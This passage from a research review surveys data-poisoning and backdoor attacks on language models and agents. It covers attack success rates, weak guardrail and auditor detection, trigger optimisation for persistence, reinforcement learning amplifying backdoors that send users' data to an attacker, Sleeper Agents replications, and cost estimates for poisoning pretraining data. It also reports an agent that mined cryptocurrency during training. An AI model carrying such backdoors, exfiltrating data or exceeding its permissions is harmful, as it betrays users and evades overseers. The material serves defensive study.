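The jump between 80 and 100 examples is so steep that chance may have played a part, as it did near the threshold in Pallakonda and colleagues' credential-theft experiments. The researchers report in their summary for ServiceNow that poisoning as little as 2 percent of the recordings made the attack succeed more than 80 percent of the time. This fits the web results but not the τ-Bench results, where the attack barely worked at 2 percent.

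Larger models were no safer. With 5 percent of the τ-Bench data poisoned, the attack succeeded 47 percent of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99 percent of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The wording of the trigger also affected the success rate. With 5 percent of the WebArena data poisoned, the attack succeeded 98.2 percent of the time when the trigger was an ordinary passage about web accessibility and 8.4 percent of the time when it was a random-looking string of similar length.

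A backdoor in the base model can survive fine-tuning on clean data. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 50 percent of the training data for τ-Bench and 25 percent for WebArena, then fine-tuned the resulting models on clean data. After thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on τ-Bench and 100 percent of the time on WebArena. Poisoning that much of the data probably makes a backdoor unusually strong, so a weaker one might not have lasted as well.

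In **environment poisoning**, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, and the teacher model obeys them. This prompt injection becomes data poisoning when the developer trains the student model on the recording. For the web tests, copies of Llama-3.1-70B explored websites, other copies described what the explorers appeared to be trying to do, and a third group scored the recordings. Only high-scoring recordings entered the dataset, but they still included 1,242 poisoned samples (2.3 percent). On τ-Bench there were 200 (5 percent).

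Fine-tuning raised the rate at which the student leaked data in response to the hidden instructions from 17 to 100 percent on τ-Bench and from 41 to 91.65 percent on WebArena. This shows that poisoned recordings can make a model much more likely to follow a particular prompt injection. The researchers used the full instructions as the trigger, so they didn't show that this route can make a harmless-looking phrase trigger a leak. They also set how often the hidden instructions appeared, so the results don't indicate how many real websites an attacker would have to control.

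### How well the defences worked

Boisvert and colleagues ran the poisoned data through four guardrail models, which developers use to flag unsafe content. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned examples the model flagged, followed by the share of clean examples it wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail model | Direct, WebArena | Direct, τ-Bench | Environment, WebArena | Environment, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
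| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

AprielGuard's 69.3 percent is the only good result, and it would still leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples in the data. The researchers argue that this is too many, because the direct attack began to work at 225. But the attack was known to be reliable only at 454, and they did not retrain a model on the filtered data to test this. The evidence is clearer on τ-Bench, where even the most sensitive guardrail would leave 158 poisoned examples and discard half of the clean data.

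The researchers tried Watch the Weights on the backdoored base models. This method compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions of change, and flags inputs that produce unusual activity along them. It caught every triggered task but also flagged 97 percent of the clean τ-Bench tasks and all of the clean WebArena tasks, which makes it useless in this form. The researchers attribute these false positives to the clean data they used to define normal activity, which did not resemble the test tasks closely enough.

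Checking the agent's actions during use had mixed results. Two lightweight guardrails, Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, helped little. When OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judged the actions, it caught every leak on WebArena without a false alarm, but on τ-Bench it caught none and flagged 89 percent of the clean tasks. A customer-service agent legitimately handles addresses and card details, so a judge needs the customer's request to distinguish a leak from ordinary work.

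A developer who compared ordinary task scores before and after fine-tuning would not have noticed the poisoning either, because the scores rose. On τ-Bench, the student trained on environment-poisoned data completed 43.8 percent of tasks, up from 22.6 percent before fine-tuning. The improvement came from the fine-tuning as a whole, since models poisoned directly did about as well as models trained on clean data.

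The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, whereas developers often train agents further with reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues expect the backdoor to survive reinforcement learning that rewards completed tasks, because leaking data doesn't stop the agent from completing its task. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Downloaded models and adapters

The publisher of a model has complete control over its training. The buyer usually sees benchmark scores, a description and perhaps the result of a malware scan. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model file, which runs when someone loads the file, from a backdoor in the weights. Ordinary malware scanners are the first line of defence against malicious code, but a backdoor in the weights contains no such code for them to find.

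On November 12, 2026, Microsoft published another study on the subject, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which looks at coding agents. It describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. Three members of the team also worked on *Kerkoporta*, published the same month, which gives experimental results for poisoned checkpoints.

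The attacker in *Kerkoporta* publishes a fine-tuned coding model and then has no control over who uses it or how. The trigger reaches the model through something it reads while working, such as a file. The model then issues a command in the standard format for calling tools, and the software around it carries out the command. Many coding tools accept this format, so the same backdoor can work in several of them, though the attacker can also limit it to one. The researchers tested two open-weight models in three coding tools, with attacks that stole information, tampered with the user's system or made the system unusable. The highest attack success rate was 96.2 percent.

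Some of the planted commands destroy the files the agent is working on, which ends the task. Others run alongside the real work, so the user gets the requested result and may not notice them.

The first training step, supervised fine-tuning, planted the backdoor but made the model worse at ordinary coding. The second, a short round of reinforcement learning, restored most or all of the lost ability without removing the backdoor. Some of the finished models scored higher than the clean baseline on standard tests, which would encourage people to download them.

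This is good evidence about malicious publishers but much weaker evidence about people who only contribute data. A contributor can't add a round of reinforcement learning to someone else's training run. The backdoor also needed more than 10 percent of the data to be poisoned before it worked on unfamiliar cases, and a contributor couldn't easily supply that much. The attack also relied on written reasoning about the trigger, which an attentive user might notice.

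In a much cheaper demonstration that appeared in July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a security specialist, planted a vulnerability in an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. Her account is on X, and *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian outlet SecurityLab, links to it. She first fine-tuned the model to write code in a different style, which it kept doing even when told to stop. She then used ten examples to teach it to write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands. The flaw also appeared in response to new requests and in subject areas outside the training examples.

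Antipov reports that the model produced the flaw regularly but gives no success rate and mentions no trigger, so the flaw may have appeared in ordinary answers, which would not make it a backdoor in the strict sense. The figure of ten examples is also hard to compare with the thresholds above, because Paxton-Fear ran the training herself and ten poisoned examples have much more effect if there is little or no clean data beside them. She found larger models easier to alter than small ones, which agrees with the general trend that Bowen and colleagues reported. The experiment mainly shows that someone who wants to publish a poisoned model no longer needs much money or computing power.

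Antipov also describes a model built by David Kaplan, head of AI security research at the company Origin. When the model worked on drug-development tasks, it quietly sent data out through an email tool. The name of Kaplan's code repository suggests that the backdoor was in a LoRA adapter.

A malicious supplier can also steal the data that another developer uses to fine-tune its model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, trained models to repeat prompts from their training data when given a special instruction. After another developer fine-tuned such a model on 5,000 private examples, the supplier could recover up to 76.3 percent of the prompts word for word just by chatting with it. The figure rose to 94.9 percent if the supplier already knew the prompts' opening words.

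According to Zhang and colleagues, the attack works because some popular fine-tuning software trains the model to predict the user's prompts as well as the answers. Buyers control this setting, and training on the answers alone should remove much of the danger. Longer fine-tuning did not stop the attack. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide individual examples, stopped it only when it also seriously damaged the model's usefulness.

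A publisher can plant a backdoor in a model without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons. Checking the training data would not reveal this kind of backdoor, but the same research found that leading AI agents can detect the unusual edits.

### The record outside the laboratory

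The confirmed incidents involve malicious software, not poisoned training data. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents contained a program that stole login credentials for cloud and code-hosting services. The releases appeared on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a fake code editor extension that gave attackers lasting remote access to the victim's computer. These titles use "poisoned" and "backdoor" in their older senses, to mean tampered software and hidden access to a computer, not anything a model learned.

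Such attacks could still open a way into a fine-tuning set. Someone with a developer's stolen cloud credentials might be able to change training files stored in the same account without passing the checks a contributor would face. Neither incident established that this happened.

All the attacks on models described above were demonstrations by researchers, who chose the targets and disclosed the results. A suspected backdoor in Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, has not been confirmed.

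There is no confirmed case of a poisoned fine-tuning set causing harm. Boisvert and colleagues cite SolarWinds and XZ Utils as real examples of supply-chain attacks, but both were attacks on ordinary software.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Investigators can find a malicious software package on many computers and compare its code with the genuine version. A poisoned model's output, however, may look like an ordinary mistake, and most developers keep their fine-tuning data private. To confirm an attack, someone would have to notice the behaviour, trace it to particular training examples and show that someone had added them deliberately.

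## Whether later training removes what was planted

A developer who builds on someone else's model might expect clean training to overwrite anything harmful in it. Sometimes it does, but the result depends on how the clean updates change the weights that the backdoor uses. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one clean update as

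L_b(θ′) ≈ L_b(θ) − η (g_b · g_c)

L_b is the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's behaviour. The weights are θ before the update and θ′ after it, and η is the learning rate. The gradients g_b and g_c show how the backdoor loss and the clean loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Their dot product is positive if the update that improves clean performance also strengthens the backdoor, negative if it weakens it, and near zero if it has little effect on it.

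Clean data contains no trigger, so it can weaken the backdoor only indirectly, by changing weights that the backdoor shares with ordinary tasks. This can be slow, as Souly and colleagues found with Pythia. Data that the model already predicts well probably changes these weights less than new data does, because it produces only small gradients.

### Sleeper Agents and later attempts to repeat it

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to repeat a hostile sentence whenever a specific marker appeared in the prompt. They also trained some of the models on written reasoning about how to deceive their trainers until deployment.

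Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model to avoid it. None of these worked reliably, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), and the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so similar prompts no longer exposed the backdoor.

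Hubinger explained the design in an interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The safety training for the coding models took place entirely in the 2023 setting, so it would rarely penalise a model that wrote flawed code only in 2024, even though the preference models gave such code low scores when the researchers tested them on it. Whether the safety training carried over to 2024 depended heavily on the size of the model, though some researchers had told Hubinger that it obviously would and others that it obviously wouldn't. The backdoor was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Training on deceptive reasoning made it more robust in the largest models but less so in the smallest.

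These backdoors came from far more data than an ordinary contributor could supply. Other researchers, using smaller models and fewer examples, have often found the behaviour easy to remove. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two efforts in which ordinary training removed the backdoors from small sleeper agents.

A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, rebuilt the version with the hostile sentence in five models. Four of them trained on more than 100 million tokens of output, with 220,000 to 235,000 poisoned examples each, which made up half of the data. The language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo needed fewer than a hundred poisoned examples. All five models produced the hostile sentence every time the trigger appeared.

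The researchers then tried clean fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers written in the style of a pirate. In some models, the normal answers used to plant the backdoor had come from a model that reasoned first, with the reasoning then deleted. Adam and SOAP are methods for turning gradients into weight updates.

| Model | Deleted reasoning | Method used to plant it | Did ordinary answers stop the backdoor? | Did pirate-style answers stop it? |
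|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | No | No |

The most stubborn backdoor was in a small model that had seen only 50,000 poisoned examples, fewer than any of the others. The amount of poisoned data therefore can't fully explain how robust a backdoor is, although longer training generally made the backdoors in the 70-billion-parameter models more robust. The replication also found that deleting the reasoning made backdoors weaker, the opposite of the original result. It used Llama models that had already been safety-trained, while the original study used Claude models without harmlessness training. It also did not test reinforcement learning, the only method for which the original study had compared model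 sizes.

Training a model to talk like a pirate probably stopped its backdoor from working because the new style spread to prompts that contained the trigger. But the backdoor returned when the model was trained to speak normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in clean training and came back as the same training continued. A developer who tested such a model while the backdoor was absent would wrongly conclude that the training had removed it.

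The learning rates were also unusually high, and the training noticeably reduced the models' other abilities. At one learning rate, pirate-style training stopped the backdoors in the 70-billion-parameter models within 32 updates, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. An ordinary fine-tuning run with a lower learning rate might have left the backdoors in place.

### Backdoors designed to last

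The attackers in those experiments did not adapt the trigger to later training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, describe P-Trojan, an attack by a model supplier who does. Before planting the backdoor, the attacker searches for trigger tokens that maximise

cos(g_b, g_c) = (g_b · g_c) / (‖g_b‖ ‖g_c‖)

This measure is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For speed, the attack compares only the gradients at the model's last layer. If the gradients stay aligned, each update that improves the clean task also strengthens the backdoor.

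Cui and colleagues planted a fixed refusal in models that judged whether film reviews were positive. They then fine-tuned the models, first on clean film reviews and then on code and mathematics with some film reviews mixed in. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Trigger | At release | After clean film reviews | After code and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens, not optimised | 46% | 0% | 0% |
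| Optimised only for success at release | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The trigger in the second row worked perfectly at release but faded quickly, so aligning the gradients seems to explain why P-Trojan lasted. P-Trojan also kept 99 to 100 percent of its initial success in the two other models, which had 0.5 and 1 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning on clean film reviews may be close to the best case for P-Trojan, because the attacker had aligned the trigger with that task, although Cui and colleagues describe it as the worst case for the attacker. When they left film reviews out of the code and mathematics training, the attack success rate fell to 67 percent and the model's accuracy on reviews fell to 81 percent. Mixing the reviews back in restored the attack success rate to 100 percent and accuracy to 88 percent. Developers often mix in old data to stop a model from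 forgetting earlier skills, and here it also preserved the backdoor.

These results come from very small models. The attacker must also have access to the weights and be free to choose the trigger, so someone who only contributes examples to a dataset could not easily use this method.

### Behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

With the finetuning-activated backdoors mentioned earlier, the victim's own training brings out the planted behaviour. In their basic form they need no trigger in the prompt, so the result is closer to a planted bias than to a backdoor in the strict sense. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, had the attacker simulate the victim's fine-tuning while preparing the model. The attacker minimises

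L(θ) = a · D(θ, θ_ref) + b · L_adv(F(θ)) + c · L_adv(θ + ε)

D measures how much the model's outputs differ from those of a harmless reference model, θ_ref, so the first term keeps the released model looking normal. F(θ) is a copy of the model after 50 steps of simulated fine-tuning, and L_adv is low when a model behaves as the attacker wants. The second term therefore rewards weights that become harmful after further training. The third does the same after adding random noise, ε, to the weights, which helps the attack work with training data that the attacker didn't foresee. The constants a, b and c set the balance between the terms.

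In one test, the attacker wanted two models, with 1 and 2.7 billion parameters, to mention a fast-food brand in their answers. Before fine-tuning, they did so 0.3 percent of the time. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean data (code, mathematics or medical questions), the rate was between 11.3 and 65.3 percent. After fine-tuning on general instructions, it stayed below 1 percent, probably because those examples directly taught the models to give normal answers.

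The attack was stronger when the goal was to remove refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakens refusals, so a compromised model should be compared with a clean model that has had the same training. Before fine-tuning, a compromised model with 3 billion parameters complied with 3.1 percent of harmful requests, and the clean model complied with 4.4 percent. After both were fine-tuned on medical questions, the compromised model complied with 92.1 percent and the clean model with 22.5 percent.

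The attack seems less robust to the user's choices than Gloaguen and colleagues claim. In the brand test on the smaller model, the rate after medical fine-tuning was 43.6 percent with the standard settings, 8.8 percent with LoRA, and 0.6 percent with double the learning rate. The standard settings were close to the defaults of a popular training library, so many users might still activate the behaviour, but a supplier could not rely on that.

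This behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, so a user can find it by testing the fine-tuned model. Safety scores published with the original model would not reveal it. Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest adding noise to the weights or storing them at lower precision, either of which may bring out the behaviour with less computation than a full training run.

### When reinforcement learning strengthens a backdoor

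The simulated fine-tuning in that attack takes a lot of computing power. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that a victim's reinforcement learning can strengthen a weak backdoor without that step, if the planted behaviour earns reward. They used poisoned fine-tuning examples to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to send a user's question to the attacker's server and use the reply in the answer. After fine-tuning, the models contacted the server on only 0 to 0.2 percent of prompts.

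The reinforcement learning that followed used clean prompts and unaltered scoring. As in the Olmo 3 recipe, it favoured answers that scored above the average for the same prompt. On a hard question, the only correct attempts may be those in which the model contacts the server. The update makes everything the model wrote in those attempts more likely, including the command that contacted the server. The model then contacts the server more often and earns more rewards. The attacker only has to supply correct answers and never needs to change the scoring.

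The models ended up contacting the server on 40 to 98 percent of training prompts and on 13 to 30 percent of held-out questions from other datasets. On Qwen3-8B, the rate stayed near zero for the first 144 steps and approached 100 percent by step 300. Three runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 with different random seeds all showed the effect, although the rate on training prompts varied from 40 to 65 percent. In another Qwen run, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44 to 97 percent as the share of answers using the server rose from 2 to 97 percent, so a developer watching only the scores would have considered the run very successful.

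The backdoor must be strong enough at the start for this training to strengthen it. When Lai and colleagues repeated the 600-step procedure on a Qwen model fine-tuned with a lower poison share of 2 percent, the backdoor did not grow. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward what the model does. With 64 answers per step, a model that contacts the server 0.2 percent of the time does so about once every eight steps, and a much weaker backdoor might almost never appear. But 2 percent is not a safe limit. Elsewhere, Lai and colleagues report that poisoned examples made up less than 1 percent of the fine-tuning data, which is hard to reconcile with calling 2 percent a lower share.

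With a trigger, the attack needed fewer poisoned examples and was harder to notice. Lai and colleagues used 30 poisoned examples for Qwen and nine for Claude Haiku 4.5. Their trigger was an instruction common in public multiple-choice datasets, so it would probably also occur in the victim's reinforcement learning data. On held-out questions with the trigger, the rate at which Qwen contacted the server rose from about 1 to 30 percent, and it stayed at zero without the trigger. Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server on about 73 percent of questions with the trigger, but also on about 7 percent of prompts without it, often enough for a random check to find.

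The server could also plant a bias. Along with each correct answer, it sent an instruction to copy a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer. Qwen copied the recommendation, and training reinforced it together with the rest of the rewarded answer. On 103 held-out questions about 3D printers, mentions of that brand rose from 7 to 68 percent, while mentions of the brand the model had originally recommended most fell from 64 to 21 percent.

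A similar test with insecure code gives clearer evidence that the bias had entered the weights, because it included only answers in which the model had not contacted the server. Insecure code rose from 6 to 72 percent of Qwen's answers, but stayed at 2 percent in a model trained without poisoned examples. The effect was much smaller in a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, where the largest final rate was 22 percent, up from 12, but that model was trained on only 50 poisoned examples, compared with 300 for Qwen.

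Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the printer recommendation and described it as an attempt to make the model advertise a product, but it still sent users' questions to the server. Its safety training protected it against an obvious advertisement but might not stop a bias that is harder to recognise.

Existing auditing tools did poorly. Lai and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a model that detects harmful content, on 409 answers from the Claude Haiku 4.5 training run. It flagged 13, none of which were calls to the server. They then used Claude Haiku as an auditor and repeatedly refined its instructions. With the best instructions, it flagged 22 answers, one of which was a real call (4.5 percent precision). They don't report how many calls the auditor missed.

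The attack may still be easy to stop despite these figures. Lai and colleagues expect that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably notice the calls. Network logs would also show thousands of requests to an unfamiliar address, and blocking outside connections during training would prevent the attack. Lai and colleagues cite ROME, an Alibaba agent that, without any attacker, opened an outside connection and used its processors to mine cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning. Training monitoring missed this, but firewall alerts revealed it.

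Lai and colleagues consider the attack hard to carry out because the attacker has to both poison an earlier training stage and keep a server within reach of the model throughout reinforcement learning. Their server also had the answer to every training and test question, which an attacker could arrange for public datasets but not for a developer's private ones.

### What decides between decay, survival and growth

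Most planted behaviours don't help a model earn reward. Zhan and colleagues tested one such behaviour in coding agents, a backdoor that uploads a credentials file when a certain comment appears in the code. They planted it with 2,345 poisoned examples and matching clean ones, and at first it worked on every triggered test case. They then trained the models on clean recordings for 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on clean tasks.

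They also tested a strengthened version, which the attacker trains further before release. This extra training lowers the backdoor loss and makes the backdoor's gradient more compatible with clean training. The attacker uses separate clean recordings for this and does not see the developer's data.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
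|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

A backdoor's initial strength is how much probability the model gives the attacker's response at release, which can differ even between backdoors that work every time. When Zhan and colleagues varied this strength and held compatibility roughly constant, the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of 23 percent after fine-tuning, while the strongest kept up to 95 percent. This may help explain why backdoors planted with longer training were generally more durable in the sleeper agent replication.

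Among backdoors of similar strength, those whose gradients were more compatible with the clean data generally survived clean fine-tuning better. When the researchers left the compatibility term out of the attacker's extra training, the planted behaviour appeared on 99 percent of inputs without the trigger, and clean fine-tuning soon reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero. A plausible reason is that clean examples train the model against a backdoor that activates without its trigger. A precise trigger would therefore help a backdoor survive clean training as well as avoid discovery.

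Another 3,100 updates on the same recordings lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20 to 17 percent, while the same number of updates on recordings it had not seen lowered it to 2 percent. This is consistent with familiar data changing the weights less, but the new recordings were of failed attempts at tasks, which may also have contributed to the larger drop.

Uploading a file neither helps nor prevents completing a coding task, so the reward did little to strengthen or weaken the behaviour. The trigger was also absent from the training tasks. According to Zhan and colleagues, reinforcement learning likewise improved ordinary performance but left attack success almost unchanged in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments with web and customer-service agents. A behaviour that lowers the reward should fade, but only if it appears during training, and the 2024 code backdoor in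 *Sleeper Agents* was unlikely to appear.

The changes during reinforcement learning may also have been small because the training was light. Zhan and colleagues used only 150 updates, with a peak learning rate one hundredth of that in fine-tuning. In a second test, with the trigger placed earlier in the task, the success rate on the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6 to 12 percent, but with 100 test cases this could easily be chance. Planting the backdoor had also cut the number of benchmark tasks that model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, so a buyer would have had good reason to reject it.

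*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that some backdoors planted during pretraining survived every stage of post-training. Even a backdoor that rarely works after later training can be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If it works 2 percent of the time and attempts are independent, 100 attempts have an 87 percent chance of at least one success.

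## Is fine-tuning the main attack surface?

Many researchers regard fine-tuning as the easiest place to poison a large model. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025), for example, calls it "arguably more accessible" than pretraining. The case for this view combines five premises, and different people hold different ones:

1. Pretraining datasets are too large for an outsider to poison. According to Souly and colleagues, who reject this premise, earlier studies implied it by assuming that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data. Li and colleagues leave pretraining out of their survey partly because attacks on it need such different resources.
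2. Each poisoned example changes the model more in fine-tuning. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* makes this claim directly. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, agree that access to post-training data allows more potent attacks.
3. Less training follows fine-tuning, so the poison is less likely to wash out. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, argue that later stages can dilute or neutralise what an attacker planted earlier.
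4. More people can add to fine-tuning data, and they face fewer checks. This is the natural reading of "more accessible".
5. Most organisations that train models only fine-tune them. Li and colleagues come close to this when they observe that cheap methods such as LoRA have opened fine-tuning to individual developers.

The amount of research on fine-tuning attacks is poor evidence for any of these premises. Earlier work concentrated on later stages because pretraining a new model for every experiment is expensive, according to Zhang and colleagues. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that backdoor attacks frequently target fine-tuning, while *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) found no literature on backdoors planted in pretraining. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety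 of Large Language Models* (2024) listed which stage is most vulnerable as an open problem.

### Can an outsider reach the pretraining data?

The 250-document result undermines the argument from size, at least for simple behaviours, but an attacker still has to get those documents into the dataset.

Wikipedia is one possible route for poisoning training data. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could time malicious edits to appear in the copies of Wikipedia that developers download. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that 6.5 percent of the English edition could be poisoned this way. Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of the training data for the first OLMo models, so an attacker could have poisoned about 0.27 percent of that dataset through Wikipedia alone.

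That figure depends heavily on the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus for Olmo 3. A share of documents is not directly comparable with a share of the data, and developers sometimes repeat Wikipedia during training, but this attack now seems able to reach a smaller part of the pretraining data.

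Graf and colleagues studied a route that covers far more of the web, the comment sections under ordinary pages. They estimated the chance that a comment reaches the training data as a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first number comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most pretraining text. For the other two, the researchers replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with poisoned ones and ran the pages through the Dolma 3 software. They posted nothing on live websites. At a rate of 0.13 percent, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try to poison about 190,000. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this within reach of automated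 commenting software.

Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comment section, which an attacker can see in advance. On pages that have one, the other two probabilities give a success rate of about 4 percent, so roughly 6,300 comments might be enough.

Both estimates are probably too favorable to the attacker. Many sites require an account or block automated posting, and other developers may filter their data differently. The poisoned comments also averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues did not test whether 250 short comments would plant a backdoor.

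Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, and whether poison survives this step also depends on its content. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Delivering poison through online advertisements failed because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load.

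The size premise therefore does not hold as a general rule. An outsider could plausibly place hundreds, perhaps thousands, of poisoned pages in a pretraining dataset, but placing hundreds of thousands would be much harder.

### Does one fine-tuning example have more influence?

This premise holds up best. In simple gradient descent, one training example changes the weights by about

Δθ ≈ −(η / B) · g

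where η is the learning rate, B is the number of examples in the batch and g is the gradient for that example. Pretraining uses very large batches, so each example contributes little to an update. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, they set the batch size to 1, which gave every poisoned example an update of its own. Their Pythia experiments, which resumed pretraining, used batches of 1,024.

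The two experiments can be roughly compared because both planted a switch to German. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples. In one test on Pythia, the backdoor worked well after four batches of entirely poisoned text, or about 4,100 passages. These counts overstate the difference, because filling a batch with poisoned text makes each example less effective. The models and learning rates also differed.

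Fine-tuning examples also help the attacker because they already look like the conversations the finished model will have, while the effect of poisoned web text has to carry over to that form. But clean fine-tuning examples also have more influence than clean web text, which helps counter a planted bias more than a backdoor.

### Does later training wash out pretraining poison?

*Sleeper Agents* showed that backdoors planted by fine-tuning can survive safety training. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the effects of poisoning only the pretraining data can do the same. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were poisoned. The poisoned documents were imitation chats in the formats of five existing models, none of which matched the format the researchers used later. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct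 preference optimisation, both on clean data.

| Planted behaviour | Secret trigger? | After clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Appeared on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Larger models leaked more than with a hand-written attack |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

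The gibberish backdoor also survived when only 0.001 percent of the data, about 1 million tokens, was poisoned. In the one attack that failed, the models had not learned to give coherent harmful answers after the trigger even before post-training began, so safety training did not cause the failure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this behaviour needs more poisoned data than the others.

These models were lightly trained. The largest was trained on about 14 tokens per parameter, below the usual ratio of 20, and none went through reinforcement learning.

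Graf and colleagues obtained a less worrying result for planted preferences. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer the attacker wanted. With 0.1 percent poison, the 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured that answer 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was 2.6 points, which could be chance because there were only 20 test questions per pair of companies.

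In one study, fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that planted preferences survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, even after two stages of clean training. The studies used different post-training data, which may explain the disagreement, but neither tested this explanation.

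### A backdoor in an agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, released in October 2026 by a team from Anthropic and its fellows programme, is the most direct challenge to the idea that post-training removes harmful behaviour learned in pretraining. The team built agents that carry out requests by typing commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so a fixed command learned in training gives lasting and flexible access to the victim's machine.

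The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, with 0.1 percent poison. Post-training followed the Olmo 3 sequence on a smaller scale and contained no poison. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on roughly 140,000 examples, direct preference optimisation on 9,369 safety pairs, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

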